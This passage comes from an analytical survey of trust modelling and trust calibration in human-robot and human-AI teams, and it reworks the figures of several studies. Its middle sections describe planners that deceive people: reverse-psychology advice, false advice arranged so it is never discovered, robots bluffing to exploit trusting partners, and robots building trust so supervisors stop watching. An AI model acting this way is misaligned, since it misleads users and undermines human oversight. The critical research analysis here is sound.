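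The model also leaves out the main benefit of the thermal images, which is that they help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Its reward calculation assumes that someone with a given level of trust is equally likely to follow either, and the controller treats the images only as a way to raise or lower trust. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the model also treats trust and workload as independent, and that they fitted it to missions in which transparency never changed, although the policies sometimes changed it rapidly. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) proposes a related model for partly automated driving, in which the dynamics of trust and workload are coupled.

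### Warning people who rely too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid estimating a level of trust. They assume that people who choose the automation believe it is better at the task than they are, and that people who do the task by hand believe the reverse. The system then needs to know only which of the two is really better:

overtrust: the person chooses the automation, but would do better by hand

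undertrust: the person works by hand, but the automation would do better

This differs from the usual definition of overtrust. Suppose someone believes a drone is right 80% of the time, but it is right only 50% of the time, and the person alone would be right 40% of the time. Their trust exceeds the drone's capability, but relying on the drone is still the better choice, so there is no reason to warn them.

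In the experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected photographs for potholes, either by hand or with the drone's automatic inspection. For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. A thunderstorm then cut this to 50%. The screen always showed the drone's reliability, and participants knew that people inspecting by hand were right about 75% of the time. During the storm, the system gave a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

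One group received no cues, and each of the other four received a different kind. The written message was "This choice might not be a good idea." The researchers analysed 116 people:

| Cue | People | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
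| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without cues, people hardly changed their behaviour, even though they could see the storm and the falling reliability figure. Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. The group that received it was also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the 12-point gain with the written message is close to what the extra manual inspections would produce. People inspecting by hand during the storm were right 86% of the time, so raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 73%.

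The experiment is good evidence that a clear message can improve reliance when a constant display does not. It doesn't show that the system had to monitor each person's choices. By design, every automatic inspection during the storm was a mistake, so a message to everyone when the storm began might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test this or cues at random times. The researchers did not ask about trust, and some people may simply have done what the message suggested.

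Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, did compare chosen cues with random ones. They object that Okamura and Yamada's rule only counts past mistakes, and ignores what kind of task the person saw the automation fail at. Their own system uses a neural network to predict how likely the user is to hand over the next task, both with a cue and without one. It shows the cue if this brings the predicted chance of reliance sufficiently closer to the automation's chance of success. (The inequality in the paper's formula points the wrong way, but its explanation and examples follow this rule.)

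Participants decided whether to read each of 60 distorted images of letters and digits themselves or give it to an AI. The system could show them the AI's confidence as a cue. For one image, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The network predicted a 66% chance that the participant would hand the image over with the cue and a 35% chance without it. Showing the cue would therefore reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of handing the image over from 50 points to 19. The system showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

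Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on 151 people who had received cues at random, then tested the system on 52 new people. They measured how well people's choices matched what the AI could read. Having fewer cues worsened this match when the cues were random but made little difference when the system chose them, and this difference in the effect of fewer cues was statistically significant. The system therefore reduced interruptions, but it did not improve reliance beyond what people had when the AI always showed its confidence. The comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because the researchers recruited the two groups at different times.

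A simpler rule that showed the AI's confidence only when a new style of image appeared might have worked here too, with no need to predict reliance. The AI's accuracy depended on the image's style, and many participants said they had learned to go by features such as a blue background.

Matching reliance more closely to the AI's ability would not always have helped the team, because the system does not account for how good people are at the task. People correctly read 84% of the images they kept. If the AI has a 60% chance of reading an image correctly, the system is designed to produce a 60% chance that the person hands it over, although the person would usually do better alone.

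### When should a robot ask for help?

A robot can sometimes avoid an unwanted intervention by asking for help first. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied this with a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. It succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which have obstacles in the way. For each object, the robot either tries on its own or asks the supervisor to steer its arm with a joystick. The supervisor can also take over unasked. The team gains 3 points if the robot succeeds, loses 4 if it fails, gains 1 if it asks for help, and gets 0 if the supervisor takes over unasked.

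The researchers fitted a model with two trust states, high and low, to data from 33 people supervising a robot. When the robot tried to pick up a hard object, supervisors with high trust let it continue 94% of the time and those with low trust 43% of the time. Supervisors nearly always let it continue with easy objects. Success with a hard object turned low trust into high trust 64% of the time, while success with an easy one had no effect. When the robot asked for help with a hard object, this appeared to restore trust 13% of the time, but the uncertainty on this estimate was 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

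Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless the chance of high trust is above about 0.73. This threshold follows almost entirely from the immediate rewards. If the supervisor lets the robot try, the attempt earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Because the supervisor sometimes intervenes, the expected reward falls to 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 points under high trust and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 under low trust. Asking earns 1 point, so the two options are equal when the chance of high trust is about 0.73. Estimating trust therefore affects the robot's choices, but planning ahead to build trust adds very little.

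The baseline policy ignored trust and never asked for help. In the second experiment, 18 new people worked with both policies in random order, with 20 easy and 20 hard objects each time. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference. Trust questionnaire scores averaged 50.7 after the trust-aware policy and 44.9 after the baseline, compared with 44 before the experiment.

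Both trust and the team's score improved. Supervisors also interrupted the robot less, but this doesn't show that their reliance better matched the robot's ability, since some interruptions prevent failures. Part of the higher score comes from the scoring rule, which gives the team a point only if the robot asks for help, even though the supervisor does the same joystick work either way.

The choice of baseline also matters. The robot never asked for help with hard objects because its average expected score was slightly higher for attempting them (1.02 points) than for asking (1 point). A robot that always asked for help with hard objects would not need to estimate trust, and based on the researchers' figures it would score about 76 (20 × 2.79 for the easy objects plus 20 × 1 for the hard ones). That is about halfway between the two median scores, but the experiment did not test such a robot.

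The observed gain of 15 points is also much larger than the model's prediction of at most about 3 points over 20 objects. In the model, the trust-aware robot averages at most 1.18 points per hard object, compared with 1.02 for the baseline. Luck with the robot's random failures may explain some of the extra gain. Supervisors may also have been good at stepping in just before a failure, which the model does not allow for. A larger trial that included the fixed rule would show how much of the gain depends on estimating trust.

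### A better comparison

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), the best-controlled recent trial, compared an AI adviser that gave explanations only when users' trust was low or high with one that never gave them and one that always did. Adapting explanations to trust generally led to more appropriate reliance and more accurate final decisions than giving none. Constant explanations helped less, and in one task doctors' diagnoses became less accurate when the adviser always gave supporting explanations.

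This rules out the simplest fixed policy, explaining everything. It doesn't rule out random timing, because people might pay more attention to any explanation that appears only occasionally. The clearest gains also came from comparing only moments when trust was low or high. Explanations can change which people reach those moments, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

Participants reported their trust after every problem, so the adviser did not have to estimate it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, but none of their methods predicted low and high trust accurately enough to replace the reports.

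## When does influencing trust become exploiting it?

Srinivasan and Thomason warn that someone could use a model of a user's trust to mislead the user. A system can also deceive people without anyone intending it. A planner rewarded only for task success will choose a false statement if its model predicts that people will act better after hearing it.

### When bad advice is the best policy

Guo, Shi and Yang show how this can happen in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. In their simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites. At each site, the robot scans for threats and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which slows the search but prevents most of the harm from a threat. With the study's weights for health and time, one site costs the team:

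| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

In the robot's Beta model of trust, a recommendation that matches what the person finds adds 10 to α, and one that doesn't adds 20 to β. The person follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement in the "disuse" model of behaviour, or do the opposite of what it recommends in the "reverse psychology" model.

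Suppose trust is one third and the robot is certain that a site contains a threat. Under reverse psychology, the expected costs are:

recommend gear: 1/3 × 61 + 2/3 × 110 = 93.7

recommend no gear: 2/3 × 61 + 1/3 × 110 = 77.3

The bad recommendation saves about 16 points because the person will probably reject it. In general, recommending gear instead of no gear changes the chance that the person wears it by 2 × trust − 1, which is negative when trust is below 0.5. Under the disuse model, the change equals trust, which is never negative, so the robot gains nothing by recommending the opposite of what it wants.

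Bad advice also makes further bad advice more useful to the robot's planner. It counts as a failure, so trust falls and the person becomes more likely to do the opposite next time. The planner can even benefit from pushing a neutral person toward distrust, because a person who reliably disobeys is as useful to it as one who reliably obeys, and failures lower trust faster than successes raise it. If α and β are both 100, a failure lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.45, while a success raises it only to 0.52.

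### Rewarding the robot for trust

To correct this behaviour, Guo, Shi and Yang add a bonus at each site where the robot's recommendation raises trust:

bonus at site k = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. At the first site, it outweighs the 16 points that bad advice would save. As the bonus shrinks, trust should rise enough that honest advice scores better than bad advice even without it. But at the last site, the robot still misleads a person whose trust is low.

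The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33. Scores are negative because they count costs.

| Robot's reward | What the robot expects from a distrustful person | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | The opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task only | Their own judgement | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
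| Task and trust bonus | The opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |

If people really do the opposite of what the robot advises, the bonus lowers the team's score by 65 points. If they use their own judgement, it raises the score by 46, because they sometimes follow the robot's bad advice. Trust ends at 0.35, barely above its starting level and well below the 0.48 reached with the robot that never has a reason to mislead. The bonus therefore seems to have reduced the manipulation but not ended it.

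The study had no human participants, and the support for its reverse psychology model comes from research on how people deal with one another. The study shows what a planner would do if people behaved this way towards robots, but not whether they do. A robot without the bonus loses roughly 100 points if its designer makes the wrong assumption about people, whichever one that is, so the designer can't just choose the safer assumption.

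A further problem with rewarding trust is that it can reduce a robot's use of reverse psychology in one situation and increase it in another. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a card game in which a robot knows whether an opponent is cheating and advises a teammate on whether to challenge. A challenge turns the cards over and exposes bad advice, but otherwise the cards stay face down. A robot rewarded only for the team's results used reverse psychology 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when the opponent was honest. When the robot was also rewarded for trust whenever trust was low, it used reverse psychology 192 times with a cheating opponent and 1,468 times with an honest one.

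When the opponent is honest, the robot recommends a challenge, the distrustful teammate declines, and nobody sees the cards, so the false advice goes undiscovered. The trust reward mostly eliminated the deceptions that the teammate would discover, while the hidden ones more than tripled. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance. But when trust was low, the teammate judged the opponent correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 73% without the trust reward and 53% with random advice. A reward for trust penalizes false advice only when it is discovered, so a designer who wants honest advice has to penalize false advice directly.

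### Taking advantage of a trusting partner

In both simulations, the robot and its human partner want the same result. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) consider partners whose goals differ. The robot knows both sets of goals, while the person knows only their own and has to infer the robot's from its actions. A trusting person assumes that the robot is not choosing those actions to influence anyone.

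In their example, a robot and a person have two turns to carry plates to a table. Only one of them can carry plates in each turn, up to a maximum of two. Both get a point for every plate on the table, minus the effort of their own carrying, which is 0.2 × (plates carried)² per turn for the robot and 0.25 × (plates carried)² for the person.

If the person knew the robot's effort cost, the robot would carry two plates each turn. It would get 4 − 2 × 0.8 = 2.4 points, and the person would get 4. Instead, the robot brings one plate on the first turn and stops. A robot that was not bluffing would do this only if its cost factor were above one third, because a second plate earns one point but adds three times that factor in effort. The trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates on the second turn. The robot then gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and the person gets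 3 − 1 = 2. Compared with the case where the person knew the effort cost, the robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table has one plate fewer.

Even a fully rational person who knows that the robot may bluff carries the two plates if they consider every cost factor from 0 to 1.5 equally likely. The bluff fails if this person has good reason to believe that the robot's cost is low, but it still works on a trusting person with the same prior belief. Users therefore need to know both what a robot can do and that it may act strategically.

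Bluffing can also backfire on the robot. In another simulation, the partners push a table toward a goal, and the robot first pulls it the wrong way to seem uninterested. If the person doesn't learn from the robot's actions, this can leave the robot worse off than simply pushing. If the person does learn, both partners do better than under the other strategies, so misleading people doesn't always harm them. But the simulated person initially greatly underestimated how strongly the robot was designed to avoid effort, so the pull also moved their belief in the right direction.

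Losey and Sadigh then asked 10 volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. In half the trials, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make people take over, which might be useful in rehabilitation, where too much assistance is a common problem. People did more of the work in these trials, and the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They were also misled about the robot's goal. Asked to rate on a seven-point scale whether the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright, they gave it 3.45, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped, though both robots had that goal. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

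Repeated contact gives people some protection against a robot's influence. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that a standard method of influence became less effective as people learned to anticipate the robot. They responded by making the robot harder to predict, which removes that protection. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* weighs influence against trust with a number between 0 and 1. The part of the plan concerned with the driver's beliefs pursues only influence when the weight is 1 and only trust when it is 0.

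### How much trust should a robot aim for?

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) describes a robot that builds trust so that its supervisor will stop watching it. While trust is low, the robot follows the plan the supervisor expects, even if that plan is slow. Once trust is high, it follows the most efficient plan, which a watching supervisor might interrupt. In an experiment that recruited 79 people, this approach took less robot work and supervisor time combined than always following the expected plan.

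The strategy was reasonable in that experiment because the robot's map was right and the supervisor's was wrong. Zahedi and Sreedharan say that aiming for complete trust is acceptable only under this assumption. If the robot might be wrong, they suggest heavily penalizing failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't seek more trust than it deserves.

Maximizing trust can also distort a robot's advice when people judge the advice by its outcome. In the simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), an injury and the delay from using protection each lose 10 points before weighting. For someone who gives health 90% of the weight and time 10%, protection loses 1 point and an injury loses 9. If there is a 30% chance of a threat, going without protection loses 2.7 points on average, so the robot should recommend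 protection. But 70% of the time no threat appears and that recommendation looks wrong, so a robot designed only to gain trust would recommend going without. In the simulation, trust was generally low when the robot and the simulated person were both very cautious, even though their values agreed.

For reasons like these, *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible. Chen and colleagues had already shown with their table-clearing model that more trust can lower a team's score when the robot often fails.

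Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a different target, "satisficing" trust, which only has to be good enough for the task at hand. The amount required changes with the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than a drone flying near civilians. If trust is too low, the team can raise it, or give a person more control so that less is required. If the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the team can lower trust, for instance with a timely warning.

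This changes what a robot should do after a failure. Suppose mapping requires trust of 50 and flying near civilians requires 80, and a mistake lowers a firefighter's trust from 85 to 55. A robot that aimed to restore the old level would apologize in either case. On Webb and Hunt's view, the robot can keep mapping without repairing trust, but near civilians it may do better to hand over the controls. Handing over is an attractive alternative because repair is unreliable. They report mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and no method has proved best.

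The best reply from supporters of calibration is that a task's requirements don't show whether a robot deserves the trust it needs. If an apology raises trust in a faulty drone to 80, trust is sufficient and the drone is still faulty. Even the amount of trust that counts as sufficient depends on reliability. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's game, a supervisor who did another job instead of watching earned 200 points if the robot succeeded and lost 200 if it failed. One who watched earned 100 for a success and 50 for stopping a failing robot. If p is the chance of failure, and a watching supervisor always stops a failing robot in time, not watching pays when

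200 − 400p > 100 − 50p

which means when p is below about 29%. Nobody can say how much trust is enough for this task without knowing the robot's failure rate.

Webb and Hunt partly accept the point, since they include dampening and describe their framework as an opportunity to calibrate trust more subtly. The two aims are compatible if the robot's capability sets an upper limit on trust and the task determines whether the team needs to reach it. When a task requires more trust than the robot's capability justifies, the team should give a person more control instead of trying to raise trust.

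### Consent and body data

A trust estimate is also personal information. Webb and Hunt would let robots share their estimates with a command centre and keep logs for analysis after a mission. This could help a team learn from a failure, but it could also show a commander which firefighters distrust their equipment. Webb and Hunt describe brain, heart and skin sensors as typically invasive and look for less obtrusive signals. In their earlier experiment with 22 people, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Because tracking movement needs no electrodes, it is also easier to do without a person's knowledge.

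Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, argue that people should know when a robot is monitoring and evaluating them, especially if it does so continuously or without asking questions. They also want designers to make trust assessments explainable and open to challenge. Their main concern is robots that judge whether people are trustworthy, but the argument also applies to systems that estimate how much people trust them. If a car misclassifies a driver's habit of watching the road as distrust, the driver can't correct the estimate unless the car discloses it.

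Agreeing to be measured does not mean agreeing to every use of the measurements. A driver who lets a car track their gaze to time its warnings, for example, has not agreed to let it use that data to find when they are easiest to persuade. *Self++* (2026), a paper on AI in virtual and augmented reality, draws on the view that manipulation undermines valid consent, and says that users must be able to consent, contest and override.

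People might agree to some deception in advance. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites user studies in which laypeople seemed open to it if it was guaranteed to benefit the team. But a robot can rarely guarantee this, because it may be confident in its information and still be wrong. If a lie ends badly, people may well judge the robot more harshly than they would for an honest mistake.

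### Is a truthful warning manipulation?

If manipulation means changing someone's behaviour to achieve a goal, all trust-aware automation is manipulative. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) comes close to using the word this way. It calls a robot's policy influential if the robot gets more reward with it than with its original policy and the person behaves differently in response, and it describes this as manipulating the person's behaviour.

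A drone's detector might be right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% in fog. If its supervisor accepts five reports in a row in fog, the drone displays a warning that gives its accuracy in those conditions. If the supervisor then starts checking reports and the team does better, the warning is influential under this definition. But it is also true and relevant, and the supervisor is still free to accept the next report.

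In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) suggest that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. The warning can meet all three conditions, and it works just as well if the drone explains that the five accepted reports triggered it. Reverse psychology stops working once the person knows about it, so it can't be transparent. The claim that all adaptation to trust is manipulation is therefore too broad.

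Even accurate messages can exploit trust, however. Suppose in the same fog, the drone shows its 50% record to supervisors who rely on it heavily and its 90% record to those who rarely do. Both figures are correct, but the second group may come to rely on a detector that is wrong half the time. A designer can avoid this by using the trust estimate to decide when a message appears, and current conditions alone to decide its content. Supervisors should also be able to look up the same figures at any time.

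## Do the models carry over to larger teams and AI advisers?

Most of the models so far describe one person's trust in one machine. But in a search team with several people and several drones, a colleague's repeated complaints may lead a supervisor to distrust a drone she has never worked with. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) found very little research on trust in such teams. AI advisers pose a different problem because the models need data on whether the machine succeeded and whether the person relied on it, and both can be hard to determine when the machine gives advice.

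### Trust that passes between teammates

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the Beta model to teams (the name stands for "trust inference and propagation"). Each person has a separate α and β for each robot. After working with a robot directly, the person updates them according to the share of its choices that were correct:

α increases by s × share correct

β increases by f × share wrong

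A person can also learn from a teammate who has just worked with the robot and reports how much they trust it. The effect depends on the gap between the two people's trust:

if the teammate trusts the robot more, α increases by ŝ × trust in teammate × gap

if the teammate trusts it less, β increases by f̂ × trust in teammate × gap

Here s and f are the weights on direct experience, and ŝ and f̂ are the weights on reports. Suppose Maya has α = 6 and β = 4 for a drone, so her trust in it is 0.60, and both report weights are 10. Her teammate Leo, whom she trusts at 0.8, has just flown the drone and reports trust of 0.90. Her α rises by 10 × 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 2.4, and her trust in the drone becomes 8.4/12.4, or 0.68. If she trusted Leo at only 0.2, her trust in the drone would rise to 0.62. If Leo, trusted at 0.8, had reported 0.30 instead, it would have fallen to 0.48.

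A report that matches Maya's own trust changes nothing. This is odd from a Bayesian point of view, because agreement from someone with separate experience should make her more certain, so later failures should reduce her trust less. But Leo's opinion may partly come from what Maya told him last week, in which case it shouldn't count as new evidence.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one randomly assigned drone at 10 locations and had three seconds to decide whether each location had a threat. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. After each session, participants saw how many correct choices their drone had made, rated their trust in it and sent the rating to their teammate. They then rated the teammate's drone and the teammate.

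The typical error (RMSE) was 5.7 points out of 100 for the better drone and 8.2 for the worse one. A version that ignored teammates' reports had errors of 8.5 and 10.7, and both differences were statistically significant. However, these errors don't show how well the model predicts new ratings, because the researchers chose its parameters to match the same ratings on which they scored it. The model used six parameters to fit each person's 16 ratings of a drone. The version without reports had only four, so it would probably have fitted somewhat worse even if reports had no effect. A stronger test would alter some of the reports before the teammate saw them and check whether trust changed accordingly.

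The model also assumes that people report their trust truthfully. That was reasonable in this experiment, where bonuses depended on the pair's joint performance. In a workplace, someone who wants to get rid of a bad drone has a reason to report high trust in it. The number of parameters is another obstacle, since a team of five people and five robots has 25 person-robot pairs and would need 150 parameters.

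### Trust in a swarm

In a swarm of dozens of robots, it makes little sense to consider trust in each robot separately, and an operator may be unable to tell how well the swarm as a whole is doing. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms With Varied Levels of Autonomy* (Nam and colleagues, 2019), operators supervised a simulated swarm searching for targets. Their trust depended more on the swarm's visible physical characteristics than on its performance, which they could not easily perceive.

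The researchers therefore put such visible features into the states of a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP but has no hidden states. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their choices, and predicted trust from the learned behaviour. A model that counted only the targets found would have relied on information the operators barely had.

### A simulated team

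Ravi Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* takes a different approach, in which every team member is a piece of software following simple rules. Simulated people and robots move around a shared space, take on tasks and communicate, and each person's trust changes with the outcomes they observe. Kalluri ran each scenario 50 times with five people and five robots, for about 33 simulated hours. Three of the five scenarios were:

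| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 | 64% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 | 51% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 | 33% |

The worst robots ended with the most trust largely because their teams began with the most. Trust rose by 18 points with the best robots and by only 3 with the worst. More surprisingly, it rose even though the worst robots were only 40% reliable. Kalluri gave each failure 1.5 times the effect of a success, so if outcomes alone determined trust, losses would be (0.6 × 1.5) / 0.4, or about 2.3 times as large as gains. In the simulation they were only 0.55 times as large. Much of the trust probably came from other rules in the program, such as those that let robots build or repair trust by communicating. The overtrust may therefore reflect those rules more than how real teams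 behave.

Kalluri compared the model with human data indirectly, by varying eight factors, measuring how strongly each correlated with simulated trust, and comparing the results with correlations from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Four of the eight correlations (those for reliability, transparency, communication and people's general propensity to trust) fell within the published margins of error. The factors' order of importance was also roughly right. But Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set how fast trust grows, so the check was not fully independent. A correlation also depends on how widely a factor varies, and the simulation varied each one across its full range, which few experiments do. Kalluri did not compare the simulated changes in trust with those of any real team, and acknowledges that the shapes of the curves remain unvalidated.

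### Advice that people accept one answer at a time

Someone who supervises a robot can leave it running for minutes, while someone who consults an AI adviser decides whether to accept each answer. Many of these decisions don't show how much the person trusts the adviser. If a doctor and an adviser independently reach the same diagnosis, the doctor will keep her diagnosis however little she trusts the adviser.

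Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance only where the participant and the AI disagreed. Each participant answered 30 problems, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times.

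These are large differences, but one decision is still weak evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a doctor's trust is low, and she then rejects a correct diagnosis. Bayes' rule gives

P(low | rejection) = (0.3 × 0.68) / (0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.40) = 0.42

Five such rejections in a row would raise the chance to 86%. But the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI 71%. If their errors were unrelated, a doctor would be wrong and the AI right in only five or six of the 30 problems, so the session would be nearly over before the evidence was convincing.

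Trusting an adviser is also different from believing a particular answer. A doctor whose trust in an AI is 8 out of 10 may sensibly reject a diagnosis it gives with 55% confidence, because the AI is better at some cases than others. An estimator that ignored the displayed confidence would count the rejection as distrust of the AI.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) also followed trust and reliance from case to case. In this pilot study, 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, each evaluated 21 short descriptions of imagined cases and accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations. A wrong decision could not harm anyone, and clinicians may rely on advice differently when treating real patients.

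### When nobody reveals the answer

Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the right answer every time, and they note that most real settings don't offer this. Without it, people may judge the adviser by whether it agrees with them. The table shows how often an AI would then appear to be right, for questions with two options and unrelated errors:

| User's own accuracy | AI is right 71% of the time | AI is right 90% of the time |
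|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 57% | 64% |
| 95% | 69% | 86% |

A Beta model given each AI's true record would predict much higher trust in the better AI. A user who guesses would see no difference between the two, and even one who is right two thirds of the time would see a difference of only 7 points.

Users also have other cues. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, a position paper based on a workshop with 70 participants, that people can treat fluent answers as evidence of correctness. Fluency would then counteract the loss of trust caused by disagreement. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer remained persuasive when participants received no feedback, so at least some users give an adviser more credit than the agreement rule predicts.

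### Estimating trust in an adviser

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use a hidden Markov model for these choices, treating each decision to follow or reject the advice as an observable sign of hidden trust. On data from experiments with people, the model predicted reliance better than several alternatives. This supports the idea that something carries over from one decision to the next. That could be trust, but it could also be people's confidence in their own answers. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which cites this model, examines how predictions of people's behaviour could be used to alter the explanations they see.

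Srinivasan and Thomason tested estimates against reported trust. One of their methods is a running score of the AI's recent record:

new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong. If r is 0.2 and the score starts at 0, two correct answers raise it to 0.36, and a mistake then lowers it to about 0.09. Other methods used the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, compared its accuracy with the user's, or weighted each outcome by the AI's confidence. The fifth method was a linear regression that predicted the change in trust after each problem.

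On 30 held-out test sessions, the methods' estimates had correlations with reported trust of 0.25 to 0.51, and the regression did best. The researchers also measured how well each method detected moments of low trust, using the F1 score. This score combines the share of low-trust moments that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are right. No method scored above 0.50, which is what a method that always answered "low" would score if a third of all moments were low-trust ones.

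This was a hard test because the methods had no ratings from the new user and started everyone at the same level. Guo and Yang's drone model, by contrast, received a rating every 10 trials. A chatbot could easily ask for an occasional rating, but Srinivasan and Thomason did not test how much a few ratings would help.

### Adding friction when trust is high

The same researchers also tested changing the AI's behaviour according to the trust that users reported. Besides the explanations described earlier, they tried two delays with the science questions. When trust was above 8, participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making their final decision. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, participants saw a 10-second message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. This delay had little effect.

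Most of these experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In a final one, 60 people answered science questions with help from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. Half saw explanations supporting the AI's answer when their trust was low, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high. When trust was low or high, the group with these adaptive explanations made correct decisions 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the other group.

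Users saw reasons for doubt only if the model had reached the other answer at least once in 10 attempts at the question. These explanations therefore appeared only when the model's answers were inconsistent, and some of the benefit may have come from this restriction rather than from matching the explanations to users' trust.

Current AI systems are far more capable than LLaMA-3.1-8B, and friction that helped with a weak adviser could do harm with a strong one. In an invented example with two-option questions, a trusting user accepts 90% of the advice that contradicts their first answer, whether or not it is right. A pause cuts this to 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice:

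| Share of contradicting advice that is right | Correct decisions without a pause | Correct decisions with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 68% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 79% |

The pause makes this user more discerning in every row, but it lowers accuracy when the advice is right more than 80% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason recognize the problem and suggest that future systems compare the user's trust with the AI's ability relative to the user's own, since high trust may be reasonable when the AI is much better at the task.

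### When the adviser has seen the same evidence

How much weight a person should give an AI's advice depends on how accurate each of them is and, according to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. People who overlook this overlap count the same evidence twice.

Suppose a doctor and an AI have both seen a blood test that favours a disease by 4 to 1. The doctor has also examined the patient, and the examination counts against the disease by 10 to 1. If the patient was equally likely to have the disease or not beforehand, the correct odds are 4/10, or a 29% chance of disease. But if the doctor treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence, she counts the blood test twice. The odds become (4 × 4)/10, or a 62% chance, and she makes the wrong diagnosis. If she trusts the AI less and counts its evidence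 as only 2 to 1, this offsets enough of the double counting to bring the chance down to 44%, and she makes the right diagnosis.

In the paper's model, a more capable AI can therefore make the team less accurate, and full trust is not always best. But with lower trust, the team makes less use of a good AI and is sooner outperformed by the AI working alone. The paper estimates each worker's trust from an experiment and treats it as fixed. In a simulation, a decision rule that corrected for trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one. The result gives designers a target for trust, but the model does not describe how a worker's trust would reach it.

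### Listening for trust in conversation

A conversation gives evidence about trust that a button press does not, because a user may ask for a source, rephrase a question or say that an answer looks wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training or prompting language models to estimate trust from the conversation so far, but they did not try it.

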